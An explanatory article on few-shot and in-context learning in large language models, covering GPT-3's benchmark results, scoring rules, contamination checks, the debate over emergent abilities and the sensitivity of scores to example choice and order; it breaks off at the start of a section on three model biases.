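# How well large language models generalise from a few examples: the evidence from GPT-3 and instruction-tuned models

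## What few-shot learning means and how it is measured

Few-shot learning, for a large language model, means doing a task after receiving a few worked examples of it in the input, with no further training. For example, given three English phrases with their French translations and then a fourth English phrase alone, the model continues the text with the French for the fourth. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made the method widely known. It described OpenAI's GPT-3, which could translate, answer trivia questions and do short arithmetic this way, occasionally matching systems trained specially for one task. Researchers have argued ever since over how far the ability extends. A model may learn something new from the examples, or the examples may mainly point it to something it had already learned in training.

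### Tokens, weights and prompts

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each token that could come next. Tokens are common words or fragments of words. To produce text, software picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

The model's predictions depend on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, of which GPT-3 has 175 billion. During pretraining, the developer feeds the model a very large body of text and repeatedly changes the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. GPT-3's pretraining covered 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. Nobody labels any of this text as a translation exercise or a quiz, though the web contains many of both.

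The prompt is the text that a user gives to a trained model, and the context window is the most text the model can take in at once. GPT-3's window was 2,048 tokens, which typically left room for 10 to 100 examples. In-context learning means doing a task from what the prompt contains, which changes the model's predictions but not its weights. Few-shot prompting is the most studied kind, but Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) point out in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* that models also adapt to plain instructions, explanations and assigned roles, and they treat all of these as forms of in-context learning.

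### The four settings

Brown and colleagues distinguish four ways of getting a language model to do a task. The translation phrases below illustrate the differences and extend a small example from Lampinen and colleagues.

Fine-tuning continues training on examples of a single task, typically thousands or more, and changes the model's weights. Afterwards, the prompt needs only the new case.

```
hello -> bonjour          (adjust the weights)
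thank you -> merci        (adjust the weights)
... thousands more pairs  (adjust the weights)

goodbye ->
```

In the few-shot setting, the model's weights stay fixed and the examples are in the prompt. Researchers call a prompt with K examples K-shot, so a prompt with three examples is 3-shot.

```
Translate English to French.
hello -> bonjour
thank you -> merci
good evening -> bonsoir
goodbye ->
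```

One-shot means a single example, in the GPT-3 paper always together with a description of the task.

```
Translate English to French.
hello -> bonjour
goodbye ->
```

Zero-shot leaves only the description.

```
Translate English to French.
goodbye ->
```

Zero-shot prompts can be hard because they are ambiguous. A request for a table of world records for the 200-metre dash, for example, doesn't specify the columns, and a person might be as unsure about them as a model. One example can make the format clear. Because examples convey the format as well as the task, an improvement from zero-shot to few-shot is harder to interpret as evidence of learning.

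For most of their tests, Brown and colleagues drew the K examples at random from the task's training set and separated them with one or two line breaks. More examples usually helped, but not always. When a dataset had separate development and test sets, they tried several values of K on the development set and ran the best one on the test set, so many of the paper's few-shot results use a K chosen for the task.

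### Scoring a multiple-choice answer

A person taking a multiple-choice test picks one of the options on the page. A base language model has no such step, since all it offers is probabilities for strings of text. The tester therefore puts each option after the question in turn and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

log P(option given question) = Σ log P(token *j* of the option, given the question and the option's earlier tokens)

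The option with the highest total could count as the model's answer, but every additional token lowers the total, so short options have an advantage. For most tasks Brown and colleagues divided the total by the number of tokens. On three datasets, ARC (school science questions), OpenBookQA (more science) and RACE (English reading exams), a different correction did better on the development data:

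score = P(option given question) ÷ P(option given only "Answer:")

The denominator is the probability of the same words when the prompt contains a cue that an answer is coming but no question. A high ratio means the question made the option much more likely.

The two rules can disagree. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) discusses a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options include "whirlpool bath", which is correct, and "puddle". Suppose that "whirlpool bath" is two tokens and "puddle" is one, and that a model gives the following invented probabilities.

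| | whirlpool bath | puddle |
|---|---|---|
| P(option given question) | 0.0002 × 0.5 = 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Log-probability per token | −9.21 ÷ 2 = −4.61 | −3.91 |
| P(option given only "Answer:") | 0.0000002 | 0.0002 |
| Ratio of the two probabilities | 500 | 100 |

The per-token rule picks "puddle" because its score, −3.91, is higher. The ratio picks "whirlpool bath" because the question makes that phrase 500 times as likely, and "puddle" only 100 times as likely. Holtzman and colleagues attribute such errors to competition between different wordings of the same idea. A model that identifies the right concept will put most of its probability on "bathtub", which is not among the options, leaving little for the rarer "whirlpool bath".

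Their own version of the ratio, with a denominator fitted to each task, raised GPT-3's zero-shot accuracy on OpenBookQA from 43.8% under the per-token rule to 58.0%. On HellaSwag, which requires choosing the best ending for a passage, the same change cut accuracy from 77.2% to 53.5%. On the easier part of ARC, the uncorrected probability beat both, at 73.5%. None of the three rules was best on all three tasks, and the gaps between them are as large as many that papers report between models.

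The tester can also avoid scoring the wording by listing the options in the prompt under letters and comparing only the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) argues for this format, which needs one pass through the model per question and doesn't penalise an answer for containing a rare phrase. But the model must be able to connect each letter with its option, and weaker models cannot. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the open model GPT-NeoX-20B answered 72.4% of the easier ARC questions correctly when they scored the text of each answer, but 26.5% with lettered options, which is about what guessing yields.

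Strong models, by contrast, score higher with letters than without. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for such tests, report that Meta's Llama3-70B scored 93.7% on the harder ARC questions with letters and 69.0% without. They also tracked a smaller model, OLMo-7B, through pretraining. Its score with letters stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, then overtook its score without them.

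A few-shot score therefore depends on the test set-up as well as the model, so comparisons across papers that used different set-ups are shaky. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) scored six small Norwegian models under two defensible set-ups, both with five examples in the prompt, and got largely opposite rankings (a rank correlation of −0.6, where −1 is an exact reversal). They then compared set-ups by how steadily scores rose with training, how clearly scores stood above chance, and how stable the ranking of models was. By those criteria, prompts with five examples did better than prompts with none in 70% of paired comparisons on their small models. This result concerns how informative the test is, and it would hold even if the examples taught the models nothing beyond the format.

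### Scoring a free answer

When a task has no list of options, the model writes its answer and the tester compares it with a reference answer. Exact match gives credit only if the two agree. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer). If the reference is "Eiffel Tower" and the model writes "Eiffel Tower in Paris", precision is 2/4, recall is 2/2 and F1 is 0.67, and exact match is zero. For translation, Brown and colleagues used BLEU, which counts overlapping runs of words.

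All three measures penalise a correct answer in unexpected words. Biderman and colleagues call this the "Key Problem" of testing language models, because the best automatic tools for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing are themselves language models. Examples in the prompt help by showing the model what form of answer the scorer will accept.

### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

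The choice of method also depends on the kind of model. A base model, such as the original GPT-3, has only been pretrained. It continues text, so it responds to an instruction only to the extent that similar text in its training data tended to precede the right kind of continuation. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on instructions paired with good responses, and papers often use the label for models that were also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. A reasoning model has been trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought (intermediate steps) before it answers. Likelihood scoring suits base models, but as *In Case You Missed It* (2024) notes, it rules out any chain of thought before the answer, so it would deprive a reasoning model of its main advantage. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday physical common sense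 in more than 100 languages, scores base models by likelihood and lets tuned models write up to 2,048 tokens. Outside testers often cannot use likelihood scoring, because many commercial services do not disclose the probabilities it requires. When a tuned model outscores a base model, part of the gap may therefore come from the difference in method.

### What counts as generalisation

A model generalises when it answers new cases correctly. Cases can be new in three ways. The easiest to handle is a new input for the same task, as when the prompt shows film reviews labelled by sentiment and the test uses other film reviews. A shifted distribution is harder. The task stays the same but the inputs change in character, for example from film reviews in the prompt to complaints about software in the test. The hardest is a new kind of task, one with no examples in the model's training data.

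*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of 449 papers, describes these differences using probabilities, with *x* as the input and *y* as the correct output. In an ordinary test, training and test data share both P(*x*) and P(*y* given *x*). A shift of inputs changes only P(*x*). A change of task also changes P(*y* given *x*), so the same sentence can need a different answer. For example, "It doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. An instruction or a few examples in the prompt can show the model which labelling rule applies.

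In few-shot tests, "new" can mean new relative to the examples in the prompt or to the pretraining text. The experimenter controls only the prompt. Developers often keep their pretraining text private, and even when it is public, it is hard to search hundreds of billions of tokens for text that resembles the test. Many claims that a model has handled an unfamiliar task therefore depend on the assumption that its training text contained nothing similar.

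Success under one shift is also weak evidence of success under another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained models on 128 examples of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other datasets for the same task. OPT 30B scored 86.0% on one of these and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%. After adjusting for accuracy on the original dataset, they found that doing better than expected on one shifted dataset was not consistently related to doing better than expected on another. The study covered only fine-tuned models of at most 32 billion weights on a single task, so the result may not carry over to prompting, but it is still a reason to distrust general claims based on one shifted test set.

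### From recognising a task to learning one

In discussing GPT-3's limitations, Brown and colleagues say they do not know whether few-shot prompting teaches the model a task or helps it identify one from its training. They describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the pretraining text contained examples just like those in the test. Further along, the model recognises a familiar task in an unfamiliar format, or adapts to a particular style of a general task such as question answering. At the other end, it learns a skill from scratch. They expect GPT-3's place in this range to vary by task. Translation must come from pretraining, since a few dozen phrases are not enough to learn French, but they think the model probably learns on the spot to unscramble words or to use a made-up word after reading its definition. They add that it is also unclear how much humans learn from scratch.

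*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) distinguishes task recognition from task learning. Task recognition is what a model can do from the inputs and labels without knowing which label goes with which input. For example, film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" are enough to suggest sentiment classification, and the model can then use what it already knows. Task learning is picking up a new mapping from the input-label pairs. One way to isolate it is to replace the labels with arbitrary symbols, so that only their pairing with the inputs carries information.

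Most mathematical theory of in-context learning describes the recognition end, according to Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*. The standard account treats the model as if it were weighing up a stock of tasks from pretraining:

P(task given examples) ∝ P(task) × P(example 1 given task) × … × P(example N given task)

P(task) is the prior, the weight a task has before any examples. Each informative example multiplies the correct task's weight relative to the other tasks', so the error from confusing tasks shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. The rate depends on the task that is hardest to distinguish from the correct one. A task with a prior of zero stays at zero however many examples follow, so this account, taken literally, rules out learning a skill from scratch.

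Much of the later dispute about few-shot learning is over where on this range a given result falls. This is hard to settle partly because a new task can be made up of familiar parts. Tong and colleagues show that a model can carry out a task with a prior of zero if given a plan that breaks the task into steps covered in pretraining, although errors build up from step to step. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) similarly argues that examples help a model retrieve tasks it met in pretraining, or tasks similar to or composed from those. Lampinen and colleagues use the word "learning" more broadly. In their view, a model that reads a truly novel definition and then uses it correctly has learned something, whatever older skills it drew on.

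## What GPT-3 did with a few examples

The evidence for few-shot learning comes largely from tests that Brown and colleagues at OpenAI ran on eight models of one design, ranging from 125 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion. All eight trained on the same amount of text and had the same 2,048-token window, so differences in their scores come mainly from size. The researchers tested each model on more than two dozen datasets with no examples, with one, and with several, usually 10 to 100. They did not fine-tune GPT-3, but most of the systems whose published scores they compared it with were fine-tuned.

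Current models score far higher than GPT-3 did. With 50 examples in the prompt, GPT-3 answered 51.5% of the harder ARC science questions correctly. Llama3-70B, a 2024 model, reached 69.0% in tests by Gu and colleagues, even without lettered options. GPT-3's 2020 results still matter because they show how much the examples improved its scores, and on which tasks.

### Scores beside the fine-tuned systems

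The table gives GPT-3's results on seven tests. All scores are percentages correct except those for SQuAD 2.0, which are F1.

| Test | Task | Examples in the few-shot prompt | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 15 | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions from memory | 64 | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
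| WebQuestions | Answer factual questions from memory | 64 | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Answer questions about a passage | 16 | 59.5 | 65.4 | 69.8 | 93.0 |
| Winogrande | Work out which word a pronoun refers to | 50 | 70.2 | 73.2 | 77.7 | 84.6 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the best ending for a passage | 20 | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 85.6 |
| ARC, harder part | Answer school science questions | 50 | 51.4 | 53.2 | 51.5 | 78.5 |

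LAMBADA shows most clearly what examples can do. The missing word always ends its sentence, but a base model has no way of knowing that. After "they walked back to the" it gives some probability to "old", because "old station" would be a perfectly good way to go on. Earlier researchers had patched the problem by banning a list of words that rarely end a sentence. Brown and colleagues instead turned each passage into a fill-in-the-blank exercise and put solved ones in the prompt, along these lines:

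```
Maria lost her keys, so she asked her sister for the spare ____. -> key
Tom packed a tent, a stove and a sleeping ____. -> bag
```

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The few-shot examples were fill-in-the-blank questions, from which GPT-3 could infer that the answer is exactly one word. Its accuracy was 10 points higher than the 76.2% it reached with no examples. The blanks seem to account for most of this gain, since the appendix lists a score of only 77.8% for the version without them. GPT-3 also needed several examples to learn the format. With one example, every model did worse than with none, and the smallest fell from 42.7% to 22.0% and stayed there with 15. The gain presumably came from learning what sort of answer to give, not from understanding the passages better.

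Examples improved GPT-3's score proportionally far more on WebQuestions than on TriviaQA, another set of factual questions. On TriviaQA GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, already above the 60.5% of T5-11B, a Google model with 11 billion weights that had been fine-tuned to answer questions. With 64 examples it passed a fine-tuned system that could look up passages in 21 million documents. On WebQuestions the examples nearly tripled the score. Sixty-four examples cannot supply the facts needed for two thousand other questions, so GPT-3 must have had much of that knowledge already and failed to produce it in the expected form without examples. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike most of its training text.

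SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, gives a broader comparison. With 32 examples per task, GPT-3 averaged 71.8. BERT-Large, a much smaller Google model fine-tuned on 125,000 examples, averaged 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system averaged 89.0. Small fine-tuned models soon passed GPT-3's score. On the development questions, GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to overtake BERT-Large. Its scores varied widely between tasks. It scored 92.0% on choosing the more plausible cause or effect of an event, close to the record of 94.8%, but did no better than chance on another task.

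On some tests, the examples made little difference. GPT-3's accuracy on HellaSwag and the harder ARC questions changed by less than half a percentage point between zero-shot and few-shot. On the original Winograd pronoun puzzles it went from 88.3% to 88.6%, which Brown and colleagues describe as "no clear in-context learning".

Averaged over 42 tests, GPT-3's few-shot accuracy rose faster with model size than its zero-shot accuracy did. On the task of removing stray symbols from a word, Brown and colleagues found that accuracy rose more steeply with the number of examples in the prompt for larger models, and concluded that larger models may be better at learning from context. On the SuperGLUE development set, the few-shot advantage over zero-shot grew from 10 points for the smallest model to 15 for the largest, but on TriviaQA it grew to 16 points at 13 billion weights and then shrank to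 7 at 175 billion, as the zero-shot score rose faster. A larger model also has more skills that examples could prompt it to use, so the gap would be expected to widen even if examples only identified the task.

### Tasks built to be new

To test whether GPT-3 could learn a new task rather than recognise one from its training, Brown and colleagues made up tasks that were unlikely to have appeared in the training text. Some were arithmetic problems in plain words, such as "What is 48 plus 76?". They generated 2,000 random problems of each of ten kinds and counted only exact answers as correct. In the few-shot setting, GPT-3 got 100% of two-digit additions and 98.9% of two-digit subtractions right. With three digits, it scored 80.2% on addition and 94.2% on subtraction. Its scores on both fell to 25 to 26% with four digits and 9 to 10% with five. It solved 29.2% of two-digit multiplications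 and 21.3% of problems that combined two operations on single digits, such as 9 × (7 + 5).

Model size mattered a lot for arithmetic. The 13-billion-parameter model solved only half of the two-digit additions and subtractions and under 10% of the other problems. Examples mattered less, since the full GPT-3 model got 76.9% of two-digit additions right without any. Its ability to add therefore came largely from training.

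The second group had five types of word puzzle. The answers were 10,000 of the most frequent English words, and each few-shot prompt included 100 solved examples.

| Puzzle | Example | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove inserted symbols | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n → succession | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Unscramble all but the first two and last two letters | opoepnnt → opponent | 8.9 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
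| Undo a rotation of the letters | lyinevitab → inevitably | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Unscramble all but the first and last letter | criroptuon → corruption | 2.3 | 8.6 | 15.1 |
| Read a word backwards | stcejbo → objects | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Because GPT-3's accuracy rose from almost nothing, Brown and colleagues think it learned to solve the puzzles from the examples it was given, though they cannot be certain the training text contained nothing similar. The puzzles are also harder for a language model than they look. GPT-3 receives text as tokens, each about 0.7 of a word on average, so it has to work out which letters a token contains before it can move them. This may be why it failed completely at reversing words.

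This is the best evidence for task learning in the 2020 results, though it isn't proof. The model had already learned the English vocabulary from which every answer comes, and training on web text had given it some practice at cleaning up garbled text. The examples may have led it to combine old skills in a new way, which would fall between recognising a task and learning one.

GPT-3 also did well on two less formal tests. With examples, it solved 65.2% of the word analogies from an old American college entrance exam, compared with 53.7% without examples and an average of 57% for applicants. Given definitions of five invented words, it used each plausibly in a sentence, though it wrote the past tense of "to screeg" as "screeghed".

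### Tasks where examples hardly helped

GPT-3 scored 49.4% with 32 examples on Word in Context (WiC), a SuperGLUE task where guessing gives 50%. The model reads two sentences and decides whether a word has the same meaning in both. One pair uses "outfitter" for a company that equips safaris and for a shop that sells boots, and the expected answer is no. Brown and colleagues tried several wordings of the task, and none helped.

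Results were similar on ANLI, a test in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. People wrote its questions in three rounds, specifically to defeat existing models. With 50 examples, GPT-3 scored 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2% on the three rounds, where guessing gives 33% and the best fine-tuned systems had reached 73.8%, 50.7% and 48.3%. GPT-3 was also weak on some reading comprehension tests. On the high-school part of the RACE exams, it scored 45.5% with no examples and 46.8% with several, against a record of 90.0%. On QuAC, a set of conversations between a student and a teacher about a text, its F1 score rose from 41.5 to 44.3, against a record of 74.4.

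Brown and colleagues noticed that many of the failures involve comparing two pieces of text. They suspected this was because GPT-3 reads only from left to right, and proposed building a model of the same size that could read in both directions. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) point out in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that Google's PaLM, which also reads left to right, did better than chance on WiC once it grew from 62 billion to 540 billion weights. Reading in both directions was therefore not necessary for that task, and a failure of few-shot prompting in 2020 was poor evidence about what the method could do later.

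### Had the model already seen the tests?

GPT-3's training text came mostly from the web, where many tests also appear, so it may have included test questions and answers. Researchers call this contamination. A model trained on a test's questions and answers can score highly on it without generalising.

OpenAI tried to keep benchmark questions out of GPT-3's training text by searching it for any run of 13 words that also occurred in a test or development set. It deleted each match along with 200 characters on either side, but kept runs that matched more than ten documents, since most of those were legal boilerplate or well-known phrases. A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books, and by the time OpenAI found it, retraining GPT-3 would have cost too much.

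After training GPT-3, Brown and colleagues measured how test questions in its training data had affected its scores. They flagged every test question that shared a run of words with any training document. For ordinary tests, the run was 8 to 13 words long, depending on the length of the questions. They then scored GPT-3 on the unflagged questions alone. If memorised answers had inflated a result, this score should be lower than the score on the full test.

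| Test | Flagged questions | Score on all | Score on clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 526 of 1,838 | 82.3 | 79.3 |
| Winograd | 164 of 273 | 88.6 | 86.2 |
| LAMBADA | 2,209 of 5,153 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 11,136 of 11,873 | 69.8 | 68.4 |
| DROP (reading with numbers) | 8,898 of 9,536 | 36.5 | 29.5 |
| QuAC | 7,315 of 7,353 | 44.3 | 54.1 |

In a quarter of the tests, more than half the questions were flagged as possibly overlapping with the training data, yet removing them barely changed most scores. In SQuAD 2.0, DROP and QuAC, none of the matches that Brown and colleagues inspected was a question with its answer. Every one was the passage the questions refer to, which the model receives in the prompt anyway. The scores for DROP and QuAC did shift a lot, probably because few clean questions were left, only 38 for QuAC.

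The results on PIQA and Winograd are less certain. PIQA's question writers drew on web pages that were in the training text, and GPT-3 scored 89.9% on the flagged questions and lower on the clean ones. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop. This suggests that the copied questions are easier, but Brown and colleagues say they cannot prove it. For Winograd, they found 132 of the puzzles in the training text, in a different format. (Their main text gives the flagged share as 45%, but their appendix table lists 164 of 273, which is 60%.) They marked both sets of results with an asterisk and dropped several other tests because the training text contained nearly all of them.

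"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reports a search of GPT-3's training text for the three-digit arithmetic problems in the test, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus". The search found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3's wrong answers also often came from failing to carry a 1, a mistake that is typical of calculating and hard to explain as misremembering a table.

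This evidence makes it unlikely that wholesale copying of answers explains most of GPT-3's scores. It is weaker against subtler overlap, because a search for identical runs of words cannot find reworded or translated questions. The clean questions may also be easier or harder than the flagged ones, which could either hide an effect of overlap or create a false one.

### Common numbers and rare numbers

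The search for arithmetic problems has a further weakness. A model might depend on its training text without ever having seen the whole problem, for instance by being better with numbers it has met more often. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested this. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text, so they used GPT-J-6B and two smaller open models, all trained on a public collection called the Pile. They counted how often each number occurs in the Pile, gave the models problems containing those numbers, and calculated a performance gap:

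gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of numbers − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

If a model had learned to multiply, the gap in accuracy between numbers that were more and less frequent in its training data should be close to zero. With two examples in the prompt, GPT-J-6B averaged 35.9% accuracy on multiplication, with a gap of 77.6 points. Its accuracy was more than 20 points higher when multiplying by 24 than by 23. On addition it averaged 88.2%, with a gap of 16.8 points. Even the less frequent numbers occurred on the order of millions of times.

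Razeghi and colleagues also replaced the operation with "#", so that the model had to work out from the examples whether to add or multiply. Going from 2 examples to 16 raised accuracy on these disguised multiplication problems from 3.1% to 11.0%. The extra examples mostly helped with common numbers, so the gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers grew from 14.1 points to 39.6. Razeghi and colleagues take this as a hint that the examples direct the model towards patterns in its training text. But the gap grew partly because accuracy was so low to begin with, since a model that gets almost every problem wrong can't have a large gap.

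They criticise OpenAI's check for searching for whole problems when the frequency of a single number already predicts much of the result. They recommend that nobody interpret a few-shot reasoning score without reference to the training text. They make no causal claim and say confounders may remain. One plausible confounder is that small and round numbers are both common in writing and easy to multiply. The effect wasn't universal, since GPT-J-6B reached 99.6% with eight examples on converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, and the gap between common and rare numbers vanished.

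The later paper *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) traced the parts of several language models that produce the answers to simple sums. It found a set of neurons (individual units of the network) that each follow a crude rule, such as becoming active when one of the numbers lies in a certain range. Together these rules account for most of the correct answers. The paper calls this a "bag of heuristics" and distinguishes it from both a proper algorithm and memorised answers. A mechanism like this could produce frequency effects without stored sums, if training refines the rules most where numbers are common, though the paper did not set out to test that.

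Addition is also awkward for such models because they write the leading digit first, whereas people add from right to left, carrying as they go. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) argues that models look one digit ahead to guess whether there will be a carry. This is not enough for 147 + 255, where the first digit of the answer depends on a carry from the tens, which add up to 9 and carry only because the units add up to 12. This one-digit rule works for many sums of two numbers but breaks down as more numbers are added, which matches the failures the study found.

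GPT-3's arithmetic scores show that it could correctly answer problems it had not seen, but not that it had a method that would work on every problem of the same kind. So "memorisation" is too strong a word for what these models do, and so is "calculation" in the ordinary sense.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

GPT-3's few-shot arithmetic on short numbers went from mostly failing at 13 billion weights to mostly working at 175 billion. Wei and colleagues collected dozens of such cases and called them emergent abilities, meaning abilities that larger models have but smaller ones lack, and that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted. They count a few-shot ability as emergent if models perform at chance up to some size and well above chance beyond it. They report that three-digit addition emerged in the 13-billion-weight GPT-3 and four- and five-digit addition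 in the 175-billion-weight model, and list similar jumps in word unscrambling, Persian question answering and broad exam knowledge.

If they are right, few-shot results from one generation of models say little about what the next will do, for useful and dangerous abilities alike. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Their argument starts from the observation that a model's prediction error falls smoothly with its number of weights, *N*. For some constant *c* and a negative exponent *α*:

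error per token = (*N* ÷ *c*)^*α*

P(one token correct) = e^(−error per token)

An exact-match score requires every token of the answer to be right. If the answer has *m* tokens and the chances are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is only an approximation, then:

P(whole answer correct) ≈ P(one token correct)^*m*

They contrast this with token edit distance, which counts the tokens that would have to change to make the answer right, and which is roughly *m* × (1 − P(one token correct)). The two behave very differently for an answer of five tokens:

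| P(one token correct) | Whole answer correct | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 16.8% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59.0% | 0.5 |

Each row improves on the one above by the same amount per token. The right-hand column falls steadily, while the middle column stays near zero and then rises sharply, so anyone who saw only the middle column would report a sudden new ability.

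Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four publicly available sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition with two examples in the prompt. The ability appeared suddenly when they scored the outputs by exact match, but improved gradually when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance. They also generated many more test problems and found that even the smallest model scored above chance, at a level too low for the original tests to detect. In BIG-Bench, a suite of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit or none. When they rescored the multiple-choice results of LaMDA, a Google model, by how much probability it gave the right option, the jumps disappeared.

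A simpler reason to distrust the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic accuracy is that OpenAI trained no model between 13 billion and 175 billion weights, so a steady rise over that range would look like a leap on the graph.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They acknowledged that exact match can hide gradual progress, and showed that on six BIG-Bench tasks the error per token was already falling while the score was still at chance. They replied that emergence also occurs on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get entirely right, and that a falling error does not by itself predict the model size at which the score will rise sharply. The first reply became much weaker when Schaeffer and colleagues showed that all-or-nothing grading of multiple choice has the same effect. The second still holds for practical purposes, because a user who needs a correct sum cannot use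 one with only 70% of its digits right.

Others have argued that some thresholds are real. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think the new measures had fully explained emergence away. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a model needs a minimum number of layers to solve at a given difficulty, however its answers are scored. This shows that sharp thresholds can exist, but not that GPT-3's arithmetic had one. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in small models even under continuous measures, but these happen during the training of one model, so they are not direct evidence about the effect of size.

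*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) summarises another sceptical account, which attributes the supposed new abilities to instruction tuning combined with larger models' predictable improvement at using examples. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested. For GPT-3's few-shot arithmetic, the evidence favours Schaeffer and colleagues, because they tested those tasks on models of the same family and the jump disappeared.

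### A retest with random tokens

Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect GPT-3's training text. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by testing open models on tasks made of random tokens, which cannot have occurred in any training text. The models were Pythia, a family ranging from 14 million to 12 billion weights whose developers saved copies throughout training, and several of Meta's LLaMA models.

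In the simplest task, the prompt contains a nonsense sequence, some filler, and then the start of the sequence again. For example, the correct continuation of "lamp forty node river yes garlic total lamp forty node" is "river". With ten-token sequences, the Pythia models with up to 70 million weights got under 5% right, the 160-million-weight model got 51.8%, and every model with at least 410 million weights got 98.6% or more. Memorised text cannot explain these results, so the models must have acquired some general ability to follow a pattern in the prompt.

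However, when Niu and colleagues built the sequences from tokens of different rarity, copying got worse as the tokens got rarer, with a correlation of about −0.7 at each model size. They judged rarity by a token's position in the model's vocabulary, where common tokens usually come first. A true copying rule would work equally well for any token. The correlation was about −0.95 early in training, then weakened to around −0.7 and stayed there. This agrees with what Razeghi and colleagues found for numbers, and the difficulty of the sums cannot be the cause here because copying involves no arithmetic.

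Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is neither memorisation nor a symbolic algorithm, and that further scaling will not remove its dependence on token frequency. The second claim goes further than their data, which stop at 12 billion weights for Pythia. On a harder version of the copying task, with ten random filler tokens inside the pattern, Pythia-12B scored 70.7% and the smaller but better-trained LLaMA 3.1 8B scored 93.7%. At least some of the limits therefore depend on how developers train a model. The instruction-tuned version of that LLaMA model scored only 73.0%.

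They also tracked these abilities during training, which bears on the dispute over sudden gains. Simple copying appeared abruptly, between the 512th and 1,000th training steps, even when they measured the probability of the right token, the kind of continuous measure that Schaeffer and colleagues recommend. Pythia's developers saved no copies of the model between those two steps, so it is unknown how abrupt the change was. Translating single words, which combines the pattern in the prompt with knowledge from training, improved slowly, and a simple formula based on the model's size could fit the improvement.

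Small changes to a task also had large effects. In one test, each example showed four random tokens followed by a copy of one of them, always from the same position, and the model had to copy the token in that position from four new ones. Pythia-12B succeeded 77.8% of the time for the first position, 22.4% for the second, 29.7% for the third and 90.1% for the last. LLaMA 3.1 8B also did much worse on the third position (33.8%) than on the last (99.1%).

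## How the choice, order and wording of examples move the score

The choice, order and wording of the examples in a few-shot prompt all change the score. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-3 on SST-2, which asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. With five random sets of examples, it scored 94.6%, 95.0%, 95.8%, 93.9% and 86.9%. A researcher who used only the fifth set would have reported about three times as many errors as one who used only the third. A few-shot score from one set of examples is therefore a single sample from a range that can be wide.

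The order of the examples alone can change accuracy by tens of percentage points. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tested every order of ten sets of four SST-2 examples on a smaller GPT-3 with 2.7 billion weights. Reordering could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. In one prompt with only two examples, putting the negative review before the positive one gave 88.5%, and swapping them gave 51.3%. Accuracy still varied widely with 16 examples and under every wording they tried.

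### Three biases

Zhao and colleagues traced the instability to three habits of the model.

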